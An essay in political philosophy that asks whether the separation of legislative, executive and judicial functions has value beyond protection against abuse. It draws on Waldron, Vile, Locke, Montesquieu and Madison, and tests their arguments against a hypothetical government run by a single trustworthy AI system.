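# Separation of Powers as a Value in Itself and Government by a Single AI System

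## The three functions of government and what it means to value their separation for itself

The separation of powers is the principle that making law, carrying it out, and judging disputes under it should stay distinct functions of government. Most of its defenders worry about what a ruler might do with all three powers at once. A smaller group thinks the separation is worth having even where nobody fears abuse. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the case for that view in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013).

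One morning, a market official writes a rule that every scale on a stall must carry a seal dated this year. At noon she inspects the stalls, finds a trader with last year's seal, and fines him. He appeals. Appeals go to her, so she hears his that afternoon. He argues that the rule does not cover his scale because he uses it only to weigh his own deliveries, and no customer buys by it. She replies that she meant all scales when she wrote the rule, and she dismisses the appeal.

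Nothing in the story makes her corrupt. She may be right about both seals in general and this trader. Many people will still feel that something has gone wrong, but it is hard to say what.

### The three functions

At eight o'clock the official legislated by making a general rule for every stall, without singling out any trader. At noon she executed the rule, or carried it out. Besides collecting fines, Waldron counts planning how to implement a law, deciding to prosecute, and enforcing court orders as execution. At four she adjudicated by deciding a particular dispute under the rule, which required her to settle a question of fact (what the trader used the scale for) and a question of meaning (whether "every scale on a stall" covers a scale that no customer sees).

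The three functions of government are legislation, execution and adjudication. According to M.J.C. Vile's *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers* (1998), the traditional theory treats all three as present wherever there is government, even if one person performs them all. Vile distinguishes these functions from what he calls tasks, such as keeping the peace or building roads. Supervising a market is a task that involves all three functions. "Function" is a safer word than "power" because it refers only to the kind of work, whereas writers on the subject have used "power" in at least five senses: the ability to get one's way, the legal authority to act, a function, a branch of government, and the people who make up that branch.

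The boundaries between the functions are not sharp. James Madison, one of the framers of the United States Constitution, conceded in *Federalist* No. 37 that nobody had yet managed to define the three "with sufficient certainty", a passage that the Heritage Foundation's *The Obscurity Which Reigns* reproduces. The market official's day illustrates the problem. Before she could fine the trader at noon, she had to decide that he had broken the rule, which is already a small judgment. When she announced at four that the rule covered all scales, she arguably added to it. Modern lawyers have terms for such mixtures, and Vile mentions "quasi-judicial" and "delegated legislation". These mixtures make it hard to sort every official act into one of three categories, but they do much less to undermine the idea that writing a rule for everybody and deciding what happens to one man are different jobs,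 which require attention to different things.

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, imagined a cadi (a judge in Muslim lands) who passes a baker's shop, finds the bread short of weight, and has the baker hanged. Waldron cites the example in discussing a stock figure of eighteenth-century writing, the despot's judge who lashes out at whoever is in front of him. The cadi announces no rule beforehand and holds no hearing, so he makes law, judges and punishes in a single act. The market official also does all three jobs herself, but she does better than the cadi because she does them one at a time. She writes a rule, then applies it, then hears an objection.

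### The rule of law

Part of what is wrong in the market concerns the rule of law, the ideal that government acts on people only through rules that are public, general, prospective (made before the conduct they govern) and fairly applied. On Waldron's account, a government should not only obey whatever laws exist but also, with rare exceptions, create law that authorises it to act against people before it does so. He draws on the Victorian constitutional lawyer A.V. Dicey, who held that the state may punish people or take their property only after a regular court, following its usual procedure, has found that they broke a definite law.

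The seal rule is general, and it is public if the official posted it. It is prospective, but only by four hours, which is too little time for a trader to get a new seal. So some of the unease comes from haste, which can be fixed without changing anyone's job. If the official posts the rule in March and begins inspections in June, the trader has three months' notice. The remaining oddity is that one person wrote the rule, enforced it and heard the appeal.

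Under the short definition, whether that fact by itself violates the rule of law depends on whether the rule was "fairly applied". The trader relied on the words of the rule, but at four o'clock the official went by what she remembered intending. Someone who thinks she could set that memory aside and judge by the words, as a stranger would, may conclude that she has fully met the definition. Waldron would ask for more, because he thinks the rule of law requires power to reach a person through distinct stages, which he calls articulated governance.

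### Instrumental, final and constitutive value

People usually defend the separation of powers as a protection against abuse. Vile's definition of the "pure doctrine" of the separation of powers opens with the claim that dividing government into three branches is essential to political liberty. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) likewise presents the United States Constitution as a design for preventing tyranny. He contrasts it with the view of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who wrote under the Nazis that an act of the Führer "was true judging", subject to no law and itself the highest justice. But Hitler both joined the functions of government and abused them, so we cannot tell from his case how much of the evil lay in joining them.

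On the protective view, separation has instrumental value, meaning it is valuable because of what it brings about. Money, for example, is valuable for what it buys. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, which is how most people value a friend's company.

Writers often say "intrinsic" when they mean "final", which is misleading. In *Federalist* No. 47, in lines that Waldron quotes, Madison wrote that no political truth had "greater intrinsic value" than the separation of the three departments. But he explained in the next sentence that whoever accumulates all three powers is a tyrant, so he valued separation as a safeguard rather than for itself.

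Christine Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that philosophers confuse two separate distinctions. One is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. The other is between a thing that is good in itself and a thing that gets its goodness from some other source. A thing can be valued as an end even if its goodness comes from another source. One of her examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) repeats, is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Its owner may value it for its own sake, but only because of the part it plays in her life, so its value as an end, or final value, depends on circumstances.

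The philosopher G.E. Moore proposed to find out what is good in itself by imagining each thing existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether it would still be good. Three separate government offices would fail this test, since they would do no good in a universe with nobody to govern. If "valuable in itself" meant passing Moore's test, the position that Waldron defends would be easy to dismiss. It is a serious position when read as a claim about final value, because it then concerns people who live under a government and can allow that separation matters only because such people exist.

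A person can also value one thing for the sake of another without treating it as a means. Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, uses the example of a wedding ring to point out this gap in Korsgaard's scheme. Rudolph values his ring for the sake of his marriage. He values it neither simply for its own sake nor as a tool, because he cares about its association with the marriage and not any useful effect it has. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a philosophy blog post, draws a related distinction between things that are of ultimate concern and things that contribute value to something larger.

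Something has constitutive value when it is valuable as a part of a larger good, not as a cause of it. A quiet room helps bring about a good conversation, but letting the other person speak is part of what a good conversation consists of. Without that, the speaker is giving a lecture, even if the room is quiet.

Someone could make three different claims about the market official's appeal. The instrumental claim is that a separate judge is valuable because separate judges catch bad officials. The constitutive claim is that an independent hearing is part of what it is to live under law. The claim about final value is that it is simply good for people subject to power to meet it in distinct forms, whatever else follows. Because the constitutive claim values separation as part of the rule of law, it needs an account of why the rule of law is good. Waldron notes that many people ground the rule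 of law in dignity, and others in liberty. If the rule of law were only a device for keeping rulers from doing harm, separation would be valuable only as part of that device, and the constitutive claim would reduce to an instrumental claim about protection.

### The trustworthy-ruler test

One way to distinguish these claims is the trustworthy-ruler test, which is to stipulate that the ruler is competent and never abusive, then consider whether anything is still lost by joining the powers. In the market example, suppose the official is honest and knows her trade. She posted the seal rule months ahead, the rule is sensible, and any independent judge would have dismissed the appeal for the reasons she gave. Has the trader still lost anything by having her hear the appeal?

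One of Waldron's examples comes close to the trustworthy-ruler test. In a story he takes from Dicey, a nobleman watched his lackeys thrash Voltaire, who was then sent to the Bastille for complaining. Waldron asks us to suppose that Voltaire deserved the thrashing. He argues that we would still want a statute, enacted well beforehand, forbidding what Voltaire did; a hearing at which Voltaire could face his accusers and give his side; and a solemn decision on how and when to carry out the sentence. Supposing the thrashing was deserved removes the injustice of one outcome, while the trustworthy-ruler test also removes the worry that the next one will be unjust.

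For the test to be useful, it must stipulate that the people under the ruler know the ruler to be trustworthy and have good grounds for it. If an official is perfectly trustworthy but the trader has no way of knowing it, the trader will reasonably worry, and the protective account already explains that harm.

If something still seems to be missing, it cannot be safety, because no danger is left. But it need not be separation valued for itself. The trader may have lost the chance to argue his case to someone who had not already taken a position on it. He may also have lost a share in making the rules he trades under, if giving the work to one official meant giving up an elected council. These are goods in their own right, and if separation matters because it secures them, its value is still instrumental. Going further requires naming the missing good and then asking whether separation causes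 it, is part of it, or is identical to it.

The test also relies on reactions that people formed in a world where officials do abuse their positions. A reader who feels uneasy about the honest official may be feeling a sensible habit of suspicion, which persists even when the thought experiment stipulates that the official is honest. The reaction therefore needs an argument to support it. If the reader feels no unease, little follows for practice, because actual rulers are not guaranteed to have good character and the protective case for separate courts would still hold.

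### Three degrees of unified AI administration

No human official meets the stipulation. It is easier to imagine someone claiming that an AI system does, since a machine takes no bribes and has no relatives who could profit from its decisions. The claim might be false, but if people came to believe it on good evidence, the protective argument would weaken in the very case where the functions were most concentrated. "Unified AI administration" here means an arrangement in which one AI system, or copies of one model under one controller, drafts, executes and adjudicates the rules. (A model is the trained program that an AI product runs on, and many copies of it can run at once.) Governments could move toward this arrangement gradually.

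In the first degree, officials use AI tools inside branches that remain separate. A council clerk drafts the seal rule with one tool, an inspector plans her rounds with another, and a judge consults a third or none. Each official makes their own decisions and answers for them. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025) describe such uses in all three branches.

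In the second degree, all the branches rely on one model. The offices remain and people still sign the decisions, but the model that proposed the words "every scale on a stall" also flags the trader's stall and recommends an answer to his appeal. The judge can reject the recommendation, but whether she judges the appeal independently will depend on how often she does so. Schneier and Sanders have a narrower worry. They accept that independent judges may choose their own AI tools, but object to a single dominant product from a large technology company spreading through the judiciary.

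In the third degree, one system performs all three functions with final authority, so no person or body outside it can set its decisions aside. The same system makes the rule the trader must follow, fines him and decides his appeal. Schneier and Sanders wrote in December 2025 that full government by AI was not coming "anytime soon". The third degree is still worth studying because it completely joins the three functions under a ruler that someone might seriously claim is trustworthy.

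Does the separation of legislation, execution and adjudication have any value beyond protection against abuse, and what would a single AI system with the last word in all three destroy? The answer to the second question depends on the first. If the separation is valuable only as protection, the trader would lose nothing it gave him if a system that people had good reason to trust replaced it.

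## Separate functions, separate persons, and checks and balances

A town that wanted to reform the market official's job could make her hear appeals by a fixed procedure and follow the wording of the rule. It could hire someone else to hear them. It could also leave all the work with her and let the town council cancel any fine it disliked. People call all three the separation of powers, although a town could adopt any one without the others. Waldron's claim is about only the first, the separation of functions, which requires that making rules, carrying them out and judging cases be distinct tasks, each with its own process.

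### Vile's pure doctrine

Vile (1998), in *The Doctrine of the Separation of Powers and Institutional Theory*, defines a "pure doctrine" that excludes all related theories. Its first element is that a government should have three branches, namely a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. The earliest versions had only two parts, and three became the accepted number in the mid-eighteenth century, although the English writer John Sadler had argued for three in 1649, on the model of the Holy Trinity. Vile thinks separate bodies make some difference even when they share work or members, because a body with its own procedures, colleagues and traditions tends to develop its own interests.

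The doctrine then assigns each branch one of the three functions, assuming that every act of government belongs to one of them. It also forbids encroachment, which means that each branch must perform only its own function. A legislature would break this rule if it tried a trader for using last year's seal, and so would a court that issued a rule about seals for the whole market.

Finally, nobody may belong to more than one branch. Vile calls this the separation of persons and notes that people often loosely equate it with the whole doctrine. This is a further requirement, because the same people could staff three separate bodies that each do a different kind of work.

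Vile expects branches arranged in this way to check one another only in what he calls a "negative" sense. A court limits the legislature by being independent of it. The court does not block bad laws, since that would be taking part in the legislature's function. The weakness of the pure doctrine is that if one branch starts doing another's work, nobody has the means to stop it. Vile offers the doctrine as a benchmark and does not recommend it. He counts the Pennsylvania constitution of 1776 and the French constitution of 1791 among its extreme forms, and he concludes that the doctrine has never by itself supported a stable and effective government.

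Sunstein (2025), in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It*, divides the rule against encroachment into six rules, since each of the three branches must keep out of the other two branches' functions. Someone might be sure that legislatures should not try cases yet see little harm in letting the executive write detailed regulations. Sunstein defends all six rules for the United States, but he says that each depends on a judgment about how particular institutions are likely to perform, not on logic alone, and that judgment could be wrong in another time or place.

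### Waldron's five principles

Waldron takes Vile's definition as his starting point but objects to one thing in it. Vile wrote the purpose of the doctrine, political liberty, into the definition itself. Waldron wants to leave the purpose open, so that someone can ask whether separating the functions serves liberty, the rule of law or something else. He then sets the principle beside four others that people often run together with it:

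- Separation of powers keeps the functions of government distinct from one another.
- Division of power keeps any one person, group or agency from holding too much political power.
- Checks and balances require one part of government to agree to what another does, which allows it to block the other.
- Bicameralism requires two assemblies of equal standing to vote for a law.
- Federalism gives some powers to the national government and reserves others for states or provinces.

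Waldron does not mind people using "separation of powers" for the whole collection of principles, but he wants them to notice that the first has a point the others do not capture.

Division of power is the principle most easily confused with the separation of powers, because giving three jobs to three bodies also spreads power. Waldron lists several reasons for wanting power spread. A corrupt or mistaken official with less power can do less damage. Rival centres of power may compete in a healthy way. A citizen whom one office turns away can try another. Americans of the founding period also disliked the idea of having any sovereign body in their constitution, like Parliament in Britain.

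These reasons do not reliably support a separation into three functions. Someone who fears concentrated power may want to split the legislature into two houses or the executive among several officers, but separating the functions requires neither. The argument from competition fits even less well. Two houses or two ministries can compete, but Waldron asks what it would mean for deciding cases to compete with making law. Separating the functions also depends on what kind of power each body gets, whereas power can be spread just as well by giving some to a body that does a bit of everything as by giving it to a court.

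### How the ideals come apart

The following cases show how separate functions, separate persons and mutual checks can each exist alone or in combination.

| Case | Separate functions | Separate persons | Mutual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same seven councillors make rules on Mondays, direct inspections on Wednesdays and hear appeals on Fridays, with a different procedure each day | Yes | No | No |
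| Three officials each run a market of their own, where each makes the rules, fines traders and hears appeals | No | Yes | No |
| Two boards with several members in common both do all three jobs, and neither can act without the other's consent | No | No | Yes |
| Vile's pure doctrine | Yes | Yes | Negative only |
| United States Constitution | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |

Something like the situation of the three officials in their separate markets has existed. Waldron quotes the constitutional historian Edward Corwin, who thought that the separation of powers in the early American state constitutions was merely verbal, and in practice came to little more than a ban on holding several offices at once. A ban of that kind doesn't stop separate people from acting together. Waldron cites two American legal scholars, Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, who argue that legislators and executive officials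 from the same party may undo the separation between them by working together.

The United States Constitution mostly separates both persons and functions. It bars members of Congress from holding other federal offices, but the Vice President presides over the Senate. The Senate also tries impeachments, so a legislative body sometimes performs a judicial function.

The president's veto is another exception. A bill that has passed both houses of Congress goes to the president, who can sign it or send it back. If he sends it back, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each house vote for it again. The veto is a check because Congress usually needs the president's agreement to make law. That same power breaches the pure doctrine, because the president heads the executive and deciding whether a general rule becomes law is part of legislating. Vile sees the veto as a limited interference that leaves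 the basic division of functions in place, since the president can obstruct a bill but cannot enact one.

Other checks involve no breach. Sunstein points out that after Congress makes something a crime, a different branch decides whether to prosecute anyone for it. A prosecutor who declines to charge a trader is doing executive work, and her decision prevents the statute from being applied to him. Sunstein values this second layer as a protection for liberty, though he admits that it does harm when the executive is lazy or corrupt and leaves good laws unenforced. He also maintains that the six prohibitions, as such, have nothing to do with checks and balances. He is right about what they require, but his main defence of this prohibition is that people are safer when two bodies have to agree before the state acts against them, which is also the usual defence of checks.

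Waldron thinks such benefits are real but at best secondary. He discusses the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, who studies arrangements that stop one person or agency from acting without another's agreement. For instance, a country whose legislature is distinct from its president can require both to agree before it declares war. Waldron replies that we distinguish judging from legislating because they are different activities, and that the difference would matter even if judges did nothing to restrain legislators.

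Functions can be separate even when power is very unequal, as in the scheme of the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. Locke held that the legislature is supreme. Vile regarded this as the main objection to counting him as a supporter of the separation of powers, but Waldron thinks Vile was wrong. The legislature comes first because officials and judges need a law before they can enforce or apply it, but that does not entitle legislators to enforce the law or decide cases under it. A town council whose rules nobody could veto would violate checks and balances, and perhaps division of power, but it could still confine itself to making rules. A supreme legislature could pass a law giving itself the courts' work. That is a good reason to add checks, but it does not make supremacy inconsistent with separate functions.

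### Marshall's complaint and Kavanagh's answer

The British constitutional theorist Geoffrey Marshall argued in *Constitutional Theory* (1971) that the doctrine of the separation of powers was thoroughly confused. The legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh sets out his reasons in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers*. He thought that nobody had defined the three functions precisely and that the word "separation" was no clearer, since writers had used it to mean mutually exclusive functions, a ban on holding two offices, the independence of one branch from another, or a scheme of interlocking checks. Marshall also found it unclear whether checks and balances are "part of, or a departure from" the theory. If they can be either, a supporter and an opponent of the presidential veto can both appeal to the separation of powers, so the doctrine doesn't help settle their argument.

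Kavanagh accepts much of this. She blames much of the trouble on the pure doctrine, especially the idea that each branch has one function. Courts manage their buildings and keep order in the courtroom, which is executive work. They also make rules about procedure and costs, which is legislative work, and in common law countries they develop the law through their decisions. Legislatures administer their own votes and settle disputes about contempt and breach of privilege. She thinks it does not help much to say that each branch has a core function and may also have minor ones, because people disagree about what the core is. Many political scientists think that a legislature's main job is to scrutinise proposals from the executive, and in many countries the executive initiates policy more than it carries it out.

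She also rejects the idea that each branch should attend only to its own work. For example, a statute that requires "reasonable care" leaves the courts to decide what care is reasonable in particular cases. The legislators who chose those words had to consider what courts are good at, and the judges have to consider what the legislators were trying to do.

But Kavanagh does not give up on the separation of powers. She distinguishes the branches by their roles and by how they work, which allows them to share functions. Courts and legislatures both make law, for example, but a legislature can make a sweeping change with no basis in existing law, while a court usually develops the law gradually from materials already there. As for Marshall's question, she answers that checks and balances belong to the separation of powers. Dividing the labour gives each institution a suitable role, and checks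 help to keep it within that role. (She justifies the whole arrangement as a joint enterprise of governing, which is a rival to Waldron's account.)

Kavanagh's examples count more against Vile's doctrine than against Waldron's principle. They show that branches do not match functions one to one, but Waldron asks only that legislative work, wherever it happens, stay distinct from executive and judicial work in conception and, as far as possible, in institutions. A court can satisfy him if it makes general rules about costs before any case arises and by a process separate from its hearings, but not if it invents a costs rule halfway through a trial to penalise a party. The vagueness of the functions is a harder problem for him, although, as she herself observes, a blurred boundary does not by itself make two activities the same.

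Kavanagh and Waldron's disagreement over whether checks are part of the doctrine is partly about how to use a phrase. Waldron's usage is more useful for the trustworthy-ruler test, because checks usually serve to catch abuse or error, and the ruler in the test leaves little of either to catch. If something is still lost by joining the powers under such a ruler, the best place to look for the loss is in the functions and in who performs them. Baros, Dufek and Kosar, in *Unpacking the Separation of Powers*, divide the concept for a more practical reason. They distinguish separate institutions, separate functions, personal incompatibility, and checks and balances so that they can identify which of these a populist government has attacked. Most of their examples come from Central Europe.

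### Separation in thought

A single power-holder can keep the functions apart in her own reasoning and procedure. Waldron calls this separation in thought and says the tradition has usually neglected it, probably for good reason.

Waldron finds an early case of it in Locke, who described a fourth power, which he called "federative", to make war, peace and alliances. Locke thought it quite different from the executive power, because standing laws can guide law enforcement at home far better than dealings with foreign states. Yet he wanted the same people to hold both powers, because both need the community's armed force, and he thought that putting that force under two commands would sooner or later bring "disorder and ruin". Waldron concludes that whoever holds both powers must be especially clear about the difference, or the government's freedom from rules in foreign affairs may spread into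 its treatment of its own people.

Waldron's next example comes from Northern Ireland during the Troubles, when judges in Diplock courts often tried criminal cases without a jury. A Diplock judge had to decide both the law and the facts. Before reaching a verdict, he would laboriously give himself the directions he would otherwise have given a jury. He then made distinct findings of fact, and went on to the sentence only after a finding of guilt. Waldron admits that the analogy is imperfect, because all of this happens within adjudication. But it does show that separation in thought can be more than a private state of mind, since a judge who sets out his directions and findings step by step gives the defendant something to examine and dispute.

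The last example is Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who held that a sovereign's powers cannot be divided. Waldron imagines two rulers who might both hold such undivided power. One blurs his powers together because they are all his, and like Bentham's cadi he hardly distinguishes judging a man from punishing him. The other has just as much power but keeps its functions distinct. He publishes laws before he uses force against anyone, so that people know what the law requires, and he sets up courts to apply those laws. The courts are also his, but their work is separate from his lawmaking. Hobbes's own sovereign is mostly like the second ruler.

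Kavanagh applies the idea to Britain, where the most senior judges used to sit in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the legislature. Defenders of the practice said that the judges brought legal expertise to lawmaking and stayed independent when deciding cases, largely because constitutional conventions restrained them. Kavanagh does not judge whether the practice was good, but argues that the separation of powers does not necessarily forbid such an overlap, as long as the judges keep their two roles separate in thought.

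Waldron nevertheless concedes that separation in thought is not enough, because a ruler who holds all the powers will find it hard to keep distinguishing them. He points out that Hobbes himself blurred them. In *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes argued that whoever holds the sword must also judge when to use it, since if one person judged and another executed, "nothing would be done". That comes close to denying that judging and executing are different. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because he can repeal them whenever he likes and so was never bound by them. But a law remains in force until the sovereign repeals it, and if he takes the difference between making and applying law seriously, he has to change the law openly before he acts against it. Waldron concludes that the tradition was wise to insist on separate institutions, offices and personnel.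 He still thinks separation in thought matters as part of that fuller arrangement, because one thing people deplore in rulers who combine the powers is that they do not even notice the difference between them.

He makes the concession because rulers sometimes lapse. That is a weak reason for separate institutions under the trustworthy-ruler test, where we could stipulate a ruler who never does. But the test as first stated assumes only an honest and able ruler, who could still punish people, always deservedly, without a published rule or a hearing. She would deny the trader something that an equally honest ruler gives him by posting the rule in March and hearing his appeal by a set procedure in July.

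## What Locke, Montesquieu, Madison and Kant argued

The writers who made the separation of powers famous worried mostly about bad rulers, but several of them also considered good ones. John Locke described a people who let one excellent man govern them, and James Madison imagined government by angels. Their accounts of such rulers help show which of their arguments pass the trustworthy-ruler test.

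### Locke on lawmakers who exempt themselves

Locke gave his best-known argument for separation in chapter 12 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Its steps are:

1. Lawmakers who must live under their own laws have a reason to make them for the public good.
2. Lawmakers who also execute the laws can exempt themselves, and can bend both the law and its execution to their private advantage.
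3. People are apt to grasp at power, so lawmakers who have this opportunity are likely to take it.
4. Lawmakers who take it acquire an interest distinct from everyone else's and lose their reason to make the laws fair.
5. Therefore the people who make the laws should not also execute them.

Suppose the market official also keeps a stall. If someone else inspects the market, she will hesitate to require an expensive new seal, because she will have to buy one too. If she inspects it herself, she can require the seal and never check her own scale. Locke's remedy was an assembly whose members disperse after making a law and become subject to it. He called this "a new and near tie upon them" to legislate for the public good.

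Waldron values this argument because it is specifically about the separation of functions. Being subject to their own laws restrains lawmakers only if they have no control over how those laws are applied, whether by choosing whom to prosecute or by deciding cases. He does not think this restraint is very strong. A fanatic may be willing to suffer under his own oppressive law, and lawmakers can escape a general law by writing it to cover only people of another race or sex.

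Locke also had a practical reason for separating the legislature from the executive. An assembly can make laws in a short time and need not sit permanently, but someone has to execute them all year round. This explains why an assembly that meets occasionally needs a separate executive, but it is not a reason to divide the work of a single ruler who is always on duty.

The argument from self-exemption fails the trustworthy-ruler test. An official with no stall, no friends in the trade and no desire for power has no private advantage to pursue, so she does not face the temptation that Locke feared.

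Locke considered rulers of this kind in the *Second Treatise*. In chapter 7, he supposes that in early times "some one good and excellent Man" came to rule by tacit consent, with no safeguard except people's confidence in his uprightness and wisdom. The trouble began with his successors. In chapter 14, Locke repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because worse princes later claim as a right the discretion that people had allowed to good ones. He gives serious warnings against designing a constitution around one person's character, but they are warnings about abuse, and they no longer apply if we stipulate that the successors will be trustworthy too.

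### Locke on the missing judge

Chapter 7 also contains an argument that depends less on the ruler's character:

1. People leave the state of nature, the condition of having no government, only by setting up a common judge with authority to settle their disputes.
2. If one ruler holds both the legislative and the executive power, nobody has the authority to decide fairly between him and a subject.
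3. Therefore he and his subjects are still in the state of nature with each other.

Locke concedes that even an absolute monarch will provide judges for quarrels among his subjects. He says people who are content with that are like those who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

An honest official can be in the position Locke describes. She and the trader disagree in good faith about whether "every scale on a stall" covers a scale that no customer sees, and however good her character, there is no third person to judge between them. It is harder to say why lacking a judge is bad when she always decides well. Locke's main answer, that the subject has everything to fear from a man corrupted by flattery and armed with power, does not apply to her.

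But Locke has another answer. In the state of nature, a person can at least judge what his own rights are and defend them as best he can. In civil society he gives up that liberty in exchange for an impartial judge. The subject of an absolute ruler has given it up and has no judge to appeal to, "as if he were degraded from the common state of Rational Creatures". This complaint passes the test at least in part, because the trader may receive only correct decisions and still have nobody to whom he can argue that one of them is mistaken.

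However, the complaint supports separating only the ruler from whoever judges disputes with the ruler. It does not show that making law and executing it should be separate. Locke did not count judging as a power equal in rank to those two. In *The Separation of Powers and the Challenge to Constitutional Democracy*, the political theorist Jacob Levy credits Montesquieu with giving it that rank and with insisting on separate institutions for it.

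Locke comes closer to a general reason in chapter 13, where he writes that the supreme executive has "no will, no power, but that of the law". An executive who acts on his own will, Locke argues, becomes a private person whom nobody has a duty to obey. By this standard, an official acts for the public when she fines a trader because a posted rule requires it, but only for herself when she fines him because she thinks his scale should have a seal, however sensible that is. This applies to honest officials as well as corrupt ones. The standard requires law to come before execution and be distinct from it, but one person could meet it by posting the rule first and keeping to it.

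### Montesquieu on liberty as tranquillity

The French jurist Montesquieu made separation a condition of liberty in Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He defined a citizen's political liberty as a tranquillity of mind that comes from each person's opinion of his own safety. The argument in that passage has three premises:

1. Political liberty is the tranquillity of people who believe they are safe.
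2. When one person or body both makes and executes the laws, citizens have cause to fear that it will make tyrannical laws and execute them tyrannically.
3. People who live with that fear are not tranquil.

It follows that there is no liberty where one person or body holds both powers. This goes further than Locke, because citizens lose their liberty as soon as they have cause to be afraid, even if the ruler has done nothing wrong. Still, separation has instrumental value here, since it matters as a cause of tranquillity. Defining liberty as a state of mind also implies, awkwardly, that people who foolishly trusted a dangerous ruler would count as free until he turned on them.

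The people in the test know that they can trust their ruler, so the test removes the fear as well as the danger. They are already tranquil, so Montesquieu's definition gives them no reason to want separate powers.

Montesquieu's picture of "Turkish justice" in Book VI of *The Spirit of the Laws* is more promising. He described a country where officials decide every case quickly and care little how they decide it. A pasha, or governor, hears that two people have a dispute, has them both beaten on the soles of their feet as he pleases, and sends them home.

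This picture of the pasha is a polemical stereotype. Montesquieu called the Turks "the most ignorant of all nations", but he was writing to change minds in France. According to Waldron, Frenchmen who were tired of endless procedures and overlapping jurisdictions had been praising Turkish courts for their simplicity, and imagined a wise judge who would look past technicalities to the moral substance of a case. Montesquieu wanted to frighten them out of this view. The Ottoman Empire had written laws and established courts, and the French orientalist Abraham Anquetil-Duperron argued against Montesquieu's account of Eastern government in *Législation orientale* (1778). The pasha is useful only as an invented example, like Bentham's cadi.

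Montesquieu defended legal formalities against those who admired simple justice. He argued that they seem excessive to someone trying to recover his property, but often too few to someone who cares about every person's liberty and security. He called the expense and delay "the price that each subject pays for his liberty". In Book XII he wrote that under the best possible criminal procedure, a man condemned to hang tomorrow would have more liberty than a pasha has in Turkey.

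Montesquieu was probably still thinking of protection when he made that remark, although it sounds as though liberty depends on how power is used against a person, whatever happens to him in the end. He reasoned that a subject with no safeguard for his innocence has none for his liberty. The condemned man had such a safeguard until a court found him guilty, whereas a pasha can be executed on a whim. The remark is still hard to square with a definition of liberty as tranquillity, since the condemned man can hardly be calm.

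One of his smaller points does better under the test. Waldron cites his worry that if a king sat as a judge and set an accused man free, nobody would know whether the man "had been acquitted or pardoned". Suppose the honest market official can both hear appeals and waive fines, and she tells the trader to go home and forget about it. She may mean that the rule never covered his scale, or that it did and she is waiving the fine out of kindness. He pays nothing in either case, but he does not know whether he may use the scale tomorrow, and his neighbours do not know whether he broke the rule. The official has not abused her powers, and she could repair the harm by saying which one she was using. The trader therefore needs her to separate the two powers in thought and to do so openly, but he does not yet need a different judge.

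Levy finds in Montesquieu an argument for separating the judge from the executive, based on the principle that nobody should judge in their own cause. The executive prosecutes crimes, which makes it a party to every criminal trial, so it cannot also be the judge. People usually defend this principle as a protection against bias, which would be unnecessary if the official were unbiased. If it is still wrong for a fair opponent to decide one's case, it is wrong for the reason Locke gave, that the subject has nobody to appeal to.

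### Are Montesquieu's arguments tautologies?

Waldron objects more bluntly that Montesquieu hardly argued for the separation of powers at all. In the famous chapter of Book XI, Montesquieu said several times that joining the powers destroys liberty, but the reasons he gave mostly repeat the claim. For instance, he wrote that if the executive consisted of members of the legislature, liberty would end "because the two powers would be united", which only redescribes the arrangement he was supposed to be criticising.

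Some of Montesquieu's other sentences contain slightly more argument. He feared that a ruler who makes tyrannical laws would execute them tyrannically, but Waldron asks why tyrannical execution should be any likelier when the same person made the laws. Perhaps Montesquieu had Locke's argument about self-exemption in mind, although it takes a lot of interpretation to find it in the text. Montesquieu also wrote that magistrates who hold every power can plunder the state through their general decisions and destroy any citizen through their particular ones. Waldron replies that this just adds two dangers together without identifying a new one that comes from combining them.

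The charge is less convincing against Montesquieu's sentence about judges. He wrote that if the judge were also the legislator, power over the citizens' life and liberty "would be arbitrary, for the judge would be the legislator". Waldron reads this as saying that joined powers are arbitrary because they are joined. But it becomes a real argument with two modest additions:

1. A decision is arbitrary if nothing settles it except the will of the person deciding.
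2. A judge can avoid arbitrariness by following a rule that he cannot change to suit the case.
3. A judge who is also the legislator can change the rule while deciding the case.
4. Therefore nothing but his will settles the case.

Montesquieu did not write out these steps, so Waldron is right that readers have had to work out the argument for him. One objection is that a ruler may have the power to change a rule but refuse to use it in the middle of a case. If the market official always reads her rules as written and changes them only for the future, the trader's appeal does not depend on her will alone. He still depends on her choosing to keep to the rule, but the test already assumes a ruler he can depend on. The argument therefore counts against an official who decides by what she remembers intending, but largely not against one who follows the rule's wording.

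Waldron thinks Madison also offered too little argument for the separation of powers. Madison quoted Montesquieu's brief reasons and said that other passages explained some of them more fully, but he did not name those passages. Waldron thinks this lack of argument is why people asked to defend the separation of powers so often defend checks and balances instead, and it is why he builds his own case from the idea of articulated governance.

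### Madison's "intrinsic value" and "very definition of tyranny"

In his two most quoted phrases on the subject, Madison seems to give the separation of powers a stronger justification than protection. Both come from *Federalist* No. 47, where he answered critics who said the proposed Constitution blended the departments of government. He agreed that the departments should be separate, and claimed "the authority of more enlightened patrons of liberty" for that principle.

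Madison's phrase "intrinsic value" does not amount to a claim about final value. He applied it to the maxim that the powers should be separate, and a maxim can be valuable because following it keeps people safe. He also wrote that the maxim was "stamped" with the authority of its patrons, so he seems to have been thinking of a coin, whose intrinsic value is the worth of its metal, apart from the stamp that vouches for it. On this reading, he meant that the maxim was sound as well as respectable. Two sentences before the phrase, in reporting the critics' objection, he had called separation an "essential precaution in favor of liberty", which describes it as a means.

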